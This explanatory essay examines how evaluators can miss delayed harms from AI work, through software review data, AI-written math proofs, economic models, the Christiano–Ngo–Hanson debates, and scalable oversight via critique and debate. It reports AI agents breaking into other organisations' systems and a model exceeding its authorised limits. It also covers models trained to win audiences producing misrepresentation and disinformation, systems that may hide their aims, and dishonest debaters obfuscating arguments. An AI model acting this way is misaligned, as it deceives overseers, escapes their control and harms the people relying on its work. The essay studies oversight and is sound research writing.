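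A larger group helps when a few people have the necessary knowledge. If one engineer in ten would recognise that the city's plan is wrong about its joints, a random panel of twenty has an 88% chance of including at least one who does. But if each engineer also wrongly objects to one sound plan in ten, 88% of sound plans will also draw an objection. The city then can't tell true warnings from false ones, like the people in the story.

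The best evidence about volume comes from software. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, Hao He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer set out in June 2025 to double each engineer's output using AI, measured in accepted pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the product. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-authored work.

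Developers reached the target after ten months. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | End of study |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed automatically by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
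| Merged into the product | 91% | 85% |

People did more careful reviewing than before. If we apply these shares to the growth in volume, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

The problem is mostly a shortage of reviewers, and the company could have restored the old workload per reviewer by doubling their number. The study didn't measure how well people understood the code, but its results don't suggest that the code baffled them. AI-authored changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging and drew about 9% more human comments, but they didn't need more rounds of revision.

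The thinner review had no obvious bad effects. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-authored code, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's software. These results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but much weaker evidence about delayed harm, because the measures all cover short periods and could miss defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. The merge rate is also a weaker sign of quality than it used to be, since AI now does much of the reviewing that decides what to merge.

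The company was unusually keen on AI and set no spending limits on its developers' tools, so other companies may see smaller changes. Even so, people there had begun to make the shift Christiano described, looking closely at a smaller share of the work and relying more on whether the results seemed all right.

### Hundreds of proofs at once

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports concerns that reviewing so many papers takes a long time and that the solutions may not be clear enough for other people to build on.

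The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and OpenAI published the results it judged significant. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. One contained a sign error that broke its main argument, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised fourteen others.

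Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) describes what reviewing the release was like. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts connected with his field and found seven relevant. A computer had formally checked only one. Another mathematician found even reading the abstracts, which filled about forty pages, overwhelming. More mathematicians or a slower release would ease this kind of difficulty.

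More readers may not help with a paper that an expert can't follow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read OpenAI's solution to one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The mathematics may be beyond him, or the model may have explained it badly. A good rewrite would fix the second problem, and OpenAI has promised clearer papers in future. Opinions of the writing varied, and one mathematician thought the papers he had seen were better than usual at citing other people's work.

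Mathematics has an unusual advantage here, because people can sometimes check a proof without understanding it. They, or an AI system, translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. In August, Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI had released solutions to ten long-standing problems, all with complete Lean proofs. OpenAI's October release was much larger, and about 42% of its main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thought that some might contain serious errors. He worried mainly about the proofs that no computer had checked.

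Even when a computer checks a proof in Lean, somebody has to understand what it checked. OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, included a Lean proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the Lean code didn't match OpenAI's paper. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A reader who trusted the paper because of the Lean code would have been relying on an argument the computer hadn't checked.

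A similar dispute followed OpenAI's announcement on 26 October that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which is part of the mathematics behind particle physics. OpenAI let a committee of five physicists decide when to release the 1,147-page proof, and the committee later published the Lean code. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026), Peter Woit of Columbia University argues that the code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official statement of the prize problem explicitly excludes unless the solver also proves further properties. If he is right, every step of the proof could be correct and the announcement would still be misleading. Lean can't detect this because it only checks the proof against the theorem in the code. People have to check whether that theorem matches the claim they care about.

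Most work that AI systems do has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. A mathematician can state exactly what a proof must establish, but a city can't define with the same precision what damage from its pipe plan residents would object to. If evaluators struggle with incomprehensible work even in mathematics, we should expect them to do worse in fields where nobody can define success so exactly.

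### Which hard cases have arrived

In late 2025, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that developers had not yet really faced the problem of overseeing systems too complex for people to understand. In his view, people could still find out what a model was doing by reading the record of its work. Some records were so long that help from another model was very useful, but he attributed this to the amount there was to read. The software study fits his account well.

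Mathematics may have produced an exception since he wrote. In early November, two months after OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof, mathematicians were still trying to understand it. But experts often need months or years to understand an important human proof, so this isn't yet good evidence that the proof is beyond them. It would be more worrying if specialists still couldn't follow it after several years and a careful rewrite.

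Hubinger was most concerned about large amounts of outcome-based training on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods, such as running a company. He had earlier estimated a 20–25% chance that such training would cause a catastrophic problem, because it rewards a system for gaining resources and influence and may produce one that hides its aims. He thought developers were doing little of it when he wrote but were clearly heading that way, and pointed to Vending-Bench, a test in which a model has to run a business profitably. If a developer trained a model on a similar task, profit would be the obvious reward, since evaluators would have trouble judging each of the thousands of small decisions behind it.

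## How competition favours actions with hidden later costs

An evaluator who can't follow an AI system's work can still insist on caution, for example by refusing to use profit as the system's training reward. But AI developers and their customers have rivals, some of whom will act on early results. Competition can favour delayed harm in three ways. Buyers and investors choose between companies on early results, so a company whose harms appear late wins business. A company that waits for slow evidence before adopting a new tool falls behind companies that don't wait. Inside each company, people shift their effort towards whatever is measured.

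Each of these mechanisms can work without the others. Buyers can select a harmful option only if somebody offers it, but nobody has to intend the harm. Waiting puts a company at a disadvantage even if the new tool turns out to be safe. Effort can shift toward measured results even in a company with no rivals, as long as the company pays for those results.

### Effort follows measurement

Economists have a standard model of how effort moves, from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. A principal is someone who hires an agent to do a job. In a simple version of the model, the agent spends effort t₁ on a task that the principal can measure and t₂ on a task that the principal can't. The agent's private cost, C(t₁ + t₂), depends only on the total, and the agent will happily do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage. The principal pays β + αx, where β is the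 fixed wage, x is t₁ plus some random error, and α is the bonus rate. Leaving out the agent's dislike of risk, the agent maximises

β + αt₁ − C(t₁ + t₂).

Moving an hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one earns the agent α more and takes no extra effort, so any bonus above zero makes the agent stop doing the unmeasured task. If the job is worthless unless that task gets done, the best bonus is zero, because an agent on a fixed wage doesn't mind how the hours are split and will split them as the principal asks. The model can therefore explain why some employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and their workers respond strongly to incentives.

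The result is this stark because the two tasks compete for the same hours and the agent has no preference between them. Many engineers care about doing sound work and won't abandon it for a modest bonus. An employer can also drop the bonus and keep the worker. A developer who trains an AI system on its results doesn't have that option, because the training requires a reward.

Investors can have the same effect on a whole company. Aghion and Stein (2008) treat the choice between growth and profit margins as a problem of this kind, and study how this choice interacts with the way the stock market evaluates companies.

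### Borrowing from later years

Hidden costs can matter even when nobody is fooled. Stein (1989) showed in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* that managers can sacrifice good investments to raise current earnings even when investors know that managers do this.

A stripped-down version of the argument goes as follows. A company would naturally earn n this year. Its managers can add b by borrowing from the future, for instance by skipping maintenance, and this costs c(b) later. Investors see total earnings, n + b, but not the two parts. They expect managers to borrow some amount and subtract it to estimate n. Each extra dollar of estimated n raises the company's market value by m dollars, because investors expect good earnings to continue. If managers give weight α to the current market value and 1 − α to the company's true value, they keep borrowing until

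αm = (1 − α)(c′(b) − 1).

The left side is what managers gain from the higher market value when they borrow one more dollar. The right side is what they lose in true value, where c′(b) is the later cost of that dollar. If the first dollar costs barely more than a dollar to repay, managers who care at all about the current price will borrow some money.

Investors guess the amount correctly, so the price is right on average and the borrowing achieves nothing. But if only one manager stops, that manager will report lower earnings, and investors will take this as a sign that the business has weakened. Everyone would be better off if all managers could prove that they weren't borrowing.

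Short-term shareholders don't always push managers to neglect the long term. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* points out that traders can profit from a long-term investment before it pays off, since the share price can rise as soon as the company invests. But this depends on investors recognising a good investment, and they can't reward a company for avoiding damage they don't know about.

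### Two pipe contractors

Suppose 100 similar cities each hire one of two contractors to maintain their water pipes, and each contractor starts with 50 cities. Alder relines pipes on schedule and charges each city $10 million a year. Birch uses an AI planner that postpones relining, and charges $8 million. Every million dollars of postponed work eventually causes $3 million of damage, but none of the damage appears before year eight. Each year, a tenth of Alder's remaining customers notice that Birch is cheaper and has no more bursts than Alder, and they switch.

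| End of year | Alder's cities | Birch's cities | Cities' savings so far | Damage still to come |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 45 | 55 | $100 million | $300 million |
| 3 | 36 | 64 | $329 million | $987 million |
| 7 | 24 | 76 | $878 million | $2.6 billion |

By the time the first extra pipe bursts, Birch serves three-quarters of the cities. Birch may not know that anything is wrong, and each city made a reasonable choice on the evidence it had.

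Now suppose that new AI planners cut costs by 5% a year and cause no hidden damage. Alder wants eight years of results before it uses any of them. By then, its rivals' costs will have fallen to $6.6 million, while Alder's will still be $10 million. Alder's caution may put it out of business even though the planners were safe.

Alder could also respond to competition from Birch by changing how it pays its own crews. They work 40 hours a week on a fixed wage, spending half their time repairing leaks and half inspecting joints. Suppose Alder adds a bonus for each leak repaired. If the crews behave like the agent in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, they might work 50 hours a week and spend all of them on leaks. Alder's repair figures would then look very good even though its crews had stopped inspecting joints.

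Stein's argument applies to Alder's managers. Suppose an extra $1 million of earnings adds $3 million to the company's market value, and the managers give the current market value a weight of one quarter. Suppose also that postponing b million dollars of work costs b + b²/2 million dollars later. The managers will then postpone $1 million of work, which will cost $1.5 million later. Investors expect this, so if the managers did the work on time, investors would still assume the usual postponement and value the company at $3 million less than if the managers had postponed it.

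A city could resist this pressure by making its contractor pay for bursts over the next fifteen years. The contractor would then have to set money aside or charge more. This works only if the city can tell which bursts the contractor caused, and if the contractor still exists when they happen.

### Getting what people can measure

Christiano describes a similar process across a whole society in the first part of his 2019 post. In his example, a campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. But nobody can learn by trial and error how to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because that takes an understanding of why a choice would turn out well. Machine learning greatly strengthens our ability to find what works by trial and error.

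Institutions then start to pursue proxies for their goals instead of the goals themselves. Companies make profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Advisers make investors who want to improve the world feel that they have, without helping them do it. Police forces produce a sense of security by suppressing complaints, and legislators pass laws designed to look as if they address real problems.

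For a while, people notice such failures, choose better proxies and ban the worst abuses. Eventually this work also becomes too complicated for human reasoning, so people hand it to systems that learn by trial and error and pursue measurable goals of their own. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile people really are getting richer, and well-informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong. There may never be a time when everyone agrees that something is. Unlike the events in Christiano's 2021 story, all this can happen without machines seizing the sensors.

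Carl Shulman, another researcher, doubted that society could stay in this state for long. He argued that if people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo problems like manipulation by click-maximising websites, and that if they could no longer do that, they would go on to lose almost all control. Christiano agreed that the period he had described might look brief to an onlooker, and said his account was misleading in that sense. He had focused on that period because he thought it was the last one in which people could still act.

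### How hard competition pushes

AI researcher Richard Ngo disputed the claim that competition favours measurable goals. In his view, chasing a metric helps an organisation only if its success depends on people who watch that metric, and hurts it if success depends on actual results. For example, a company that maximises revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that seeks sustainable growth.

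Ngo also thought that most institutions have plenty of slack. The biggest technology companies have huge cash reserves, voters hardly look at legislation, and governments already regulate finance, health care and education to prevent much smaller harms. He thought innovation, which is hard to measure, was the economy's main driver, and he expected the wealth from AI to reduce the pressure on institutions to hand power to algorithms.

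Christiano replied that he was assuming measurable goals become easier to pursue relative to other goals, so that whoever pursues them controls a growing share of resources. He wasn't assuming any increase in competition. He added that making money and surviving for a long time are also measurable goals, and that companies use short-term measures that lead towards them.

This answers the bankruptcy example well, but it also limits the worry, because a company that wants to survive for decades has a reason to avoid damage that would ruin it in year eight. It has much less reason to avoid damage that falls on somebody else or that nobody will trace. Bankruptcy also works slowly, since it can't remove Birch from the market until the pipes burst.

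The two also disagreed about how far into the future training can account for outcomes. Ngo distinguished measurements that are easy enough for developers to use as training feedback from more demanding ones that people use to judge a system after its release. For example, thousands of researchers might spend years studying what the most powerful systems do. A system that never trained on their verdicts would have had little practice at fooling them, and selection over many years is too slow to give it much more.

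Christiano expected the two sorts of measurement to be closer together. He thought that collecting 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans was quite realistic, and that a method able to handle tasks lasting from a second to a month would need little further improvement to handle two-year tasks. He also pointed out that both measurements are attempts to see whether a system is doing well, while nobody can cleanly define what people really want.

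Ngo is right that a long study can find damage that a quick rating misses, and developers who act on such studies have a real defence against delayed harm. But the study has to last long enough. A system trained on Christiano's 10,000 one-year plans would learn to manage pipes as Birch does. Neither Ngo nor Christiano claimed to know whether a system trained on short tasks would learn simply to be helpful on longer ones. Christiano roughly estimated the chance at between 25% and 75% if developers tried hard.

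### The objection from economics

The economist Robin Hanson made a broader objection in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. He read Christiano as predicting a disastrous version of a familiar problem, in which agents know and do things that their principals can't see. This lets agents collect agency rents, meaning more than the principal would otherwise have to pay them, and principals also get less of what they want. Hanson expected these losses to grow roughly in proportion to the work done, so if AI agents did twice as much, people would lose about twice as much to agency problems but also gain about twice as much value.

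He argued that nothing in the large literature on agents suggests that cleverer agents make principals worse off. Models in that literature usually assume perfectly rational agents, yet principals' losses in them are still modest. He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubted that the child would do worse with more capable ones. He thought people who consider AI a special case should have to show why.

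In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson report that Christiano didn't expect unusually high rents. He was concerned that ordinary rents would make AI systems collectively rich and influential. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. People might have more wealth but a smaller share of influence over the future. Principal-agent models don't cover what agents later do with their gains.

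Carlier and Davidson also questioned how much the literature can show. After an extensive search, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models assume that the principal knows every action available to the agent. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that it is easy to write a model in which a principal rewards an outcome without knowing of a harmful way to achieve it. The conclusion follows so directly that economists have paid it little attention. Hanson was unconvinced, replying that human agency relations are also full of this kind of ignorance, so economists would have good reason to model it if it mattered. He said that those who think it matters for AI should model it.

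Hanson is persuasive about intelligence, but his list of things that make agency problems harder includes hidden actions and noisy information about outcomes. Evaluators face hidden actions when they can't follow the work, and noisy information when results arrive after eight years of other changes. His argument is therefore somewhat reassuring about clever AI systems whose work people can check, but much less so about systems whose work they can't. Carlier and Davidson point out that competition between AI agents should reduce rents, because a principal can pick the agent with the smallest incentive problem. But the cities in the example could choose between contractors, and most still picked Birch.

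The historical record is another reason to doubt the general story. Ben Garfinkel, who commented on Carlier and Davidson's work, observed that since the industrial revolution people have relied on more and more proxies and pursued them harder, while life has kept getting better. Anyone who argues that AI will be different has to explain this record. One possible explanation is that people noticed most of the resulting damage in time to correct it, which would be harder if change became much faster.

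### Harm without misaligned systems

In Christiano's account, AI systems pursue goals that people wouldn't choose. Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, argued in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) that the danger can come from interactions among many companies and AI systems. In his main story, companies automate their management because those that do so outcompete the rest. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, and their boards and regulators lose track of what the companies are doing. Together, the companies use up resources people need to live, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Critch calls this process "agent-agnostic" because if one company held back, another would take its place.

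*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and co-authors, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over these roles, that need weakens, and votes and consumer choices may not make up for it. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, has less reason to keep its citizens content. Each replacement can save money and please customers at the time, and all of this can happen without any AI system seeking power or deceiving anyone.

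Critics replied that these stories depend on an unstated assumption of misalignment. Christiano argued that if each system in Critch's story really served its owner, the owners would learn of the danger and could use their systems to help prevent it. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, similarly doubted that gradual disempowerment would happen if developers could align each system with its designers' intentions at little extra cost.

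The criticism is strongest for disasters that would also destroy the owners. Hardly anyone wants a company to use up the oxygen, however profitable that would be, and an AI adviser that let this happen without a warning would serve its owner badly. Owners would have a strong reason to try to agree on a way to prevent such a disaster, though they might still fail.

It is much weaker when owners gain and other people pay. If Birch's owners know about the coming bursts and plan to sell the company in year six, an AI system that does exactly what they want will postpone the relining. Even perfect alignment with the owners would not prevent this harm, so cities need some way to foresee the damage and make the contractor pay for it. If the owners would be horrified to learn about the bursts, their planner either made a mistake or is misaligned, and better alignment would prevent some of the harm.

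### A test with simulated customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a model to win customers also makes it less honest. In three simulated markets, models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each market used 1,024 real product descriptions, biographies or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. The audience was 20 characters played by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Each character read two competing messages, commented on them and chose one.

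El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model on the message that most of the audience preferred, together with the model's reasoning. Text feedback also trains the model to predict the audience's comments. A stronger model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for harmful content. The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's share of wins against the untrained one, minus 50%.

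| Market | Model | Gain, percentage points | Content checked | Share flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | +5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | +4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% |
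| Social media | Llama | +2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% → 5.5% |

El and Zou also found more populist rhetoric in the election statements and more encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts. Some of the false claims were small. One trained model wrote that a case for a sports watch was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78. The models made such claims despite instructions to be truthful.

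The percentages in the paper's summary sound more dramatic than the figures in its table. For example, the "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" is Llama's increase from 2.3% to 2.6%, or about three more deceptive pitches in every thousand. The untrained model's rate varied by more than that when GPT-4o repeated the check. Disinformation on social media nearly tripled for Qwen but fell for Llama. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but won hardly any more customers. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, but not with models trained on randomly chosen messages, so fine-tuning itself may have caused some of the errors.

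Real people who compared product descriptions by the trained and untrained Llama models chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. This supports the simulated gain in sales, but it doesn't show that people chose those descriptions because of the false claims. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members described only by age, income and similar facts, misrepresentation and populism rose again. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

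The simulated customers also never received what they had bought, so they couldn't return the watch case, leave a bad review or avoid the seller next time. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise made-up claims. This should limit the problem when customers find out quickly, as they would with a watch case. The simulation is more realistic for a purchase whose faults take eight years to appear, because customers go on choosing for years without knowing about them.

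Some protection already exists. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o mini on election content, OpenAI's service rejected the job. They met no similar restriction on training models for sales or social media.

### What developers did in 2026

AI developers are under the same pressures as the contractors. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy that sets out which safeguards its models need. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This condition is defensible, since a pause by one company may achieve little if less careful rivals carry on. But it makes caution depend on the size of the company's lead, and a company that waited eight years for evidence would lose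 any lead it had.

Later that year, two developers did pause some of their work. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of its training and a longer hold on its largest planned run, which resumed on 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during tests, reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after another incident, OpenAI paused further work on its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

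These decisions delayed the companies' work, and OpenAI lost a product, while their rivals kept working. They are good evidence that companies can show restraint despite competition. But we can learn little from them about slow harms, because everyone could see what had gone wrong, and no executive had to give up a release over damage that might appear years later. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in within days, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents by 20 July. OpenAI had also withdrawn its flattering GPT-4o update within days in 2025.

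Wei Dai argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to deploy an AI system while they can see an unsolved safety problem, but may well deploy it if the remaining problems are obscure or hard to understand. Solving a visible problem can then do harm, because it removes a reason to wait and leaves less time to work on the hidden ones. Dai concludes that making a hidden problem visible is almost as valuable as solving it.

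Readers questioned both halves of the argument. One doubted that leaders stop even for obvious problems, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". The pauses of 2026 are evidence for Dai's view on this point, while Anthropic's change of policy is evidence against it. Another reader was wary of arguing against plainly useful work on the grounds that other people might respond badly to it. Dai mentions a reply, which he attributes to Christiano, that researchers may have to solve visible problems first to learn how to solve hidden ones. This seems right for delayed harm, since a developer who can't correct damage that appears within a week is unlikely to correct damage that takes eight years to appear.

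Dai's advice also applies to the pipe contractors. Suppose an engineer shows in year two that old joints weaken faster than Birch's planner assumes. No pipe has burst yet, but cities can now ask both contractors about their joints, insurers can raise Birch's premiums, and Alder can advertise the work that used to make it look expensive. Postponing that work would then start to put Birch at a competitive disadvantage six years before the damage arrived.

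## Using AI to help people evaluate, and where it fails

An engineer who discovers how fast old joints weaken exposes a hidden harm, but by then the city has followed the plan for two years. An AI system might find the mistake in the plan before it takes effect. It could read the whole plan, trace each forecast to its source and explain the weak point to an evaluator, who could then reject the plan years before any damage appeared. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that help people evaluate work they could not evaluate unaided.

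### Critique and decomposition

In critique, one AI writes a plan, another lists the plan's faults, and the evaluator reads both before giving a score. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code. The critics also reported flaws that didn't exist, so people still had to check each complaint. In one experiment, larger models were better critics but also produced work that was harder to criticise. Critique will keep working only if critics improve at least as fast as the work gets harder to criticise.

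Decomposition splits a hard question into easier ones. The city could ask how many kilometres of old pipe the plan leaves unlined, how many extra bursts to expect from each kilometre, and what a burst costs. An evaluator can answer the first by adding up the schedule, and the city's accountants can answer the third. The answer to the second depends on the doubtful assumption about joints. Splitting it further leads to a question about old joints in wet soil that nobody in the city can answer.

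In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a similar doubt about frontier science. He imagines a huge team of ordinary online workers assessing a new result in string theory. They seem badly placed to judge it, even if the task is split into small pieces and AI systems debate the issues for them.

### Debating the pipe plan

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and co-authors proposed in 2018, sets two equally capable AI systems against each other in front of a judge. The judge's verdict determines both systems' training reward, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one AI writing a large change to a program while another reviews it. The two AIs argue about narrower and narrower points until the dispute depends on which version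 of a software library the company runs, which a person can look up without understanding the rest of the code.

Suppose the city's AI planner took its forecast for old joints from the records of a city with drier soil. A debate might go like this:

| The opposing AI | The planner | What the judge can check |
|---|---|---|
| The plan postpones 40% of the relining due in the next eight years. | Every postponed section passed a recent inspection. | The total, by adding up the schedule |
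| Those inspections looked for leaks and didn't test the joints. | Joints of this age lose only 1% of their strength a year. | The inspection reports |
| That figure comes from a city with dry soil. | Soil makes little difference. | The source of the figure and a soil map |
| Wet soil weakens these joints three times as fast. | No local records support that. | Twenty old joints, if a crew digs them up and tests them |

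The judge could settle the first three points in an afternoon. The fourth needs new evidence, but the city now knows from the debate what to collect and where to dig. If the twenty joints are much weaker than the planner's forecast implies, the evaluator has a good reason to reject the plan in its first year.

The judge still has to predict the number of bursts in year eight from the strength of a joint today. If the test results fit both forecasts, the judge has to choose between them on the arguments alone. The opposing AI also has to question the dry-soil records, which it may not do if it learned about pipes from the same data as the planner.

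### What the 2025 theorem proves

A dishonest debater can defend a false claim by splitting it into so many parts that nobody can find the false one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with prime numbers. A quick test can show that a very large number has factors, yet finding them may be practically impossible. The dishonest debater says the number is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Its opponent can show that at least one of these claims is false but can't identify which. A pipe planner could similarly defend its plan street by street against an opponent that expects many bursts but can't predict which streets they will happen on.

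In prover-estimator debate, one AI, the prover, splits its claim into q subclaims. Its opponent, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false part. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim again. This continues through d levels until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

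Suppose one of q subclaims is false and neither AI can identify it. The estimator can give each subclaim a 1/q chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is wrong by only 1/q. The prover's reward is proportional to the size of the error it exposes, so it gains very little from obfuscation.

The theorem depends on how sensitive the argument is to small errors. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being misjudged, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of changing. For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find it effective. Overturning that majority would take serious flaws in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ = 4. An argument that fails if any one of ten steps fails has ρ = 10.

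Let V be the prover's payoff. If an honest prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is ρ-stable, it can expect

E[V] ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)

whatever the estimator does. Against any prover, honest or not, some estimator can limit the average payoff to

E[V] ≤ P(the prover's answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

The estimator can make η smaller by doing more computation. A prover that often gives wrong answers therefore earns less than an honest one with a stable argument. The estimator's computation grows in proportion to q·2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. The factor 2^(3q) is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each step can split a claim into only a few subclaims. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the original theorem caused by a faulty definition of stability.

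An honest prover whose only arguments are unstable will lose even though it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as an error on the side of safety. That is true for the pipes, because rejecting a sound plan means relining them on schedule and spending more money, but it is less true where refusing to act can also do serious damage.

The theorem also assumes that people judge the final, simplest claims correctly. If engineers wrongly believe that a joint is strong whenever it looks clean, debate can make them confident in a wrong answer. If neither AI knows how wet soil affects old joints, the honest prover can't answer every subclaim, so the guarantee that it wins doesn't apply. The estimator can still prevent the planner from gaining from a bluff, but the debate won't reveal when the pipes will burst.

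### Experiments with human and AI judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on 507 people and several AI models. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects. Judges chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. For comparison, some judges questioned a single AI consultant that argued for one statement, sometimes the false one.

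| Judges and method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| People, debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| People, single consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| People, debate with weighted voting | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |

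Debate helped people, but an individual judge still did only modestly better than a coin toss. Individual judges started below 50%, so a debate that merely confused them into guessing at random would have raised their accuracy by nearly nine points, more than half of the sixteen-point gain. Voting gave more useful accuracy. The gain on related points was not statistically significant, so the experiment gives little reason to think that people carried over what they learned.

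In most settings, debate helped AI judges less than it helped people, partly because the AI judges already knew many of the answers. Even where debate helps them less, AI judges can be more accurate than people. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested judges on claims about COVID-19. After debates, people were right 70.1% of the time, and AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time.

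Elasky and colleagues examined when debate helps a weaker AI judge mark a stronger AI's work. Using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, they compared debate, in which a critic objects to the stronger AI's answer, with a setting in which the stronger AI defended its answer unopposed. Debate raised the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models. It made no detectable difference in the other two. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the results suggest that before relying on a critic,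 a developer should test whether it recognises wrong answers better than the judge does and whether the judge checks its objections.

A single critique brought most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. For the city, one good objection about dry soil would help more than prolonging the argument. Judges improved mainly by approving fewer wrong answers, which matters in training because each such approval rewards a mistake.

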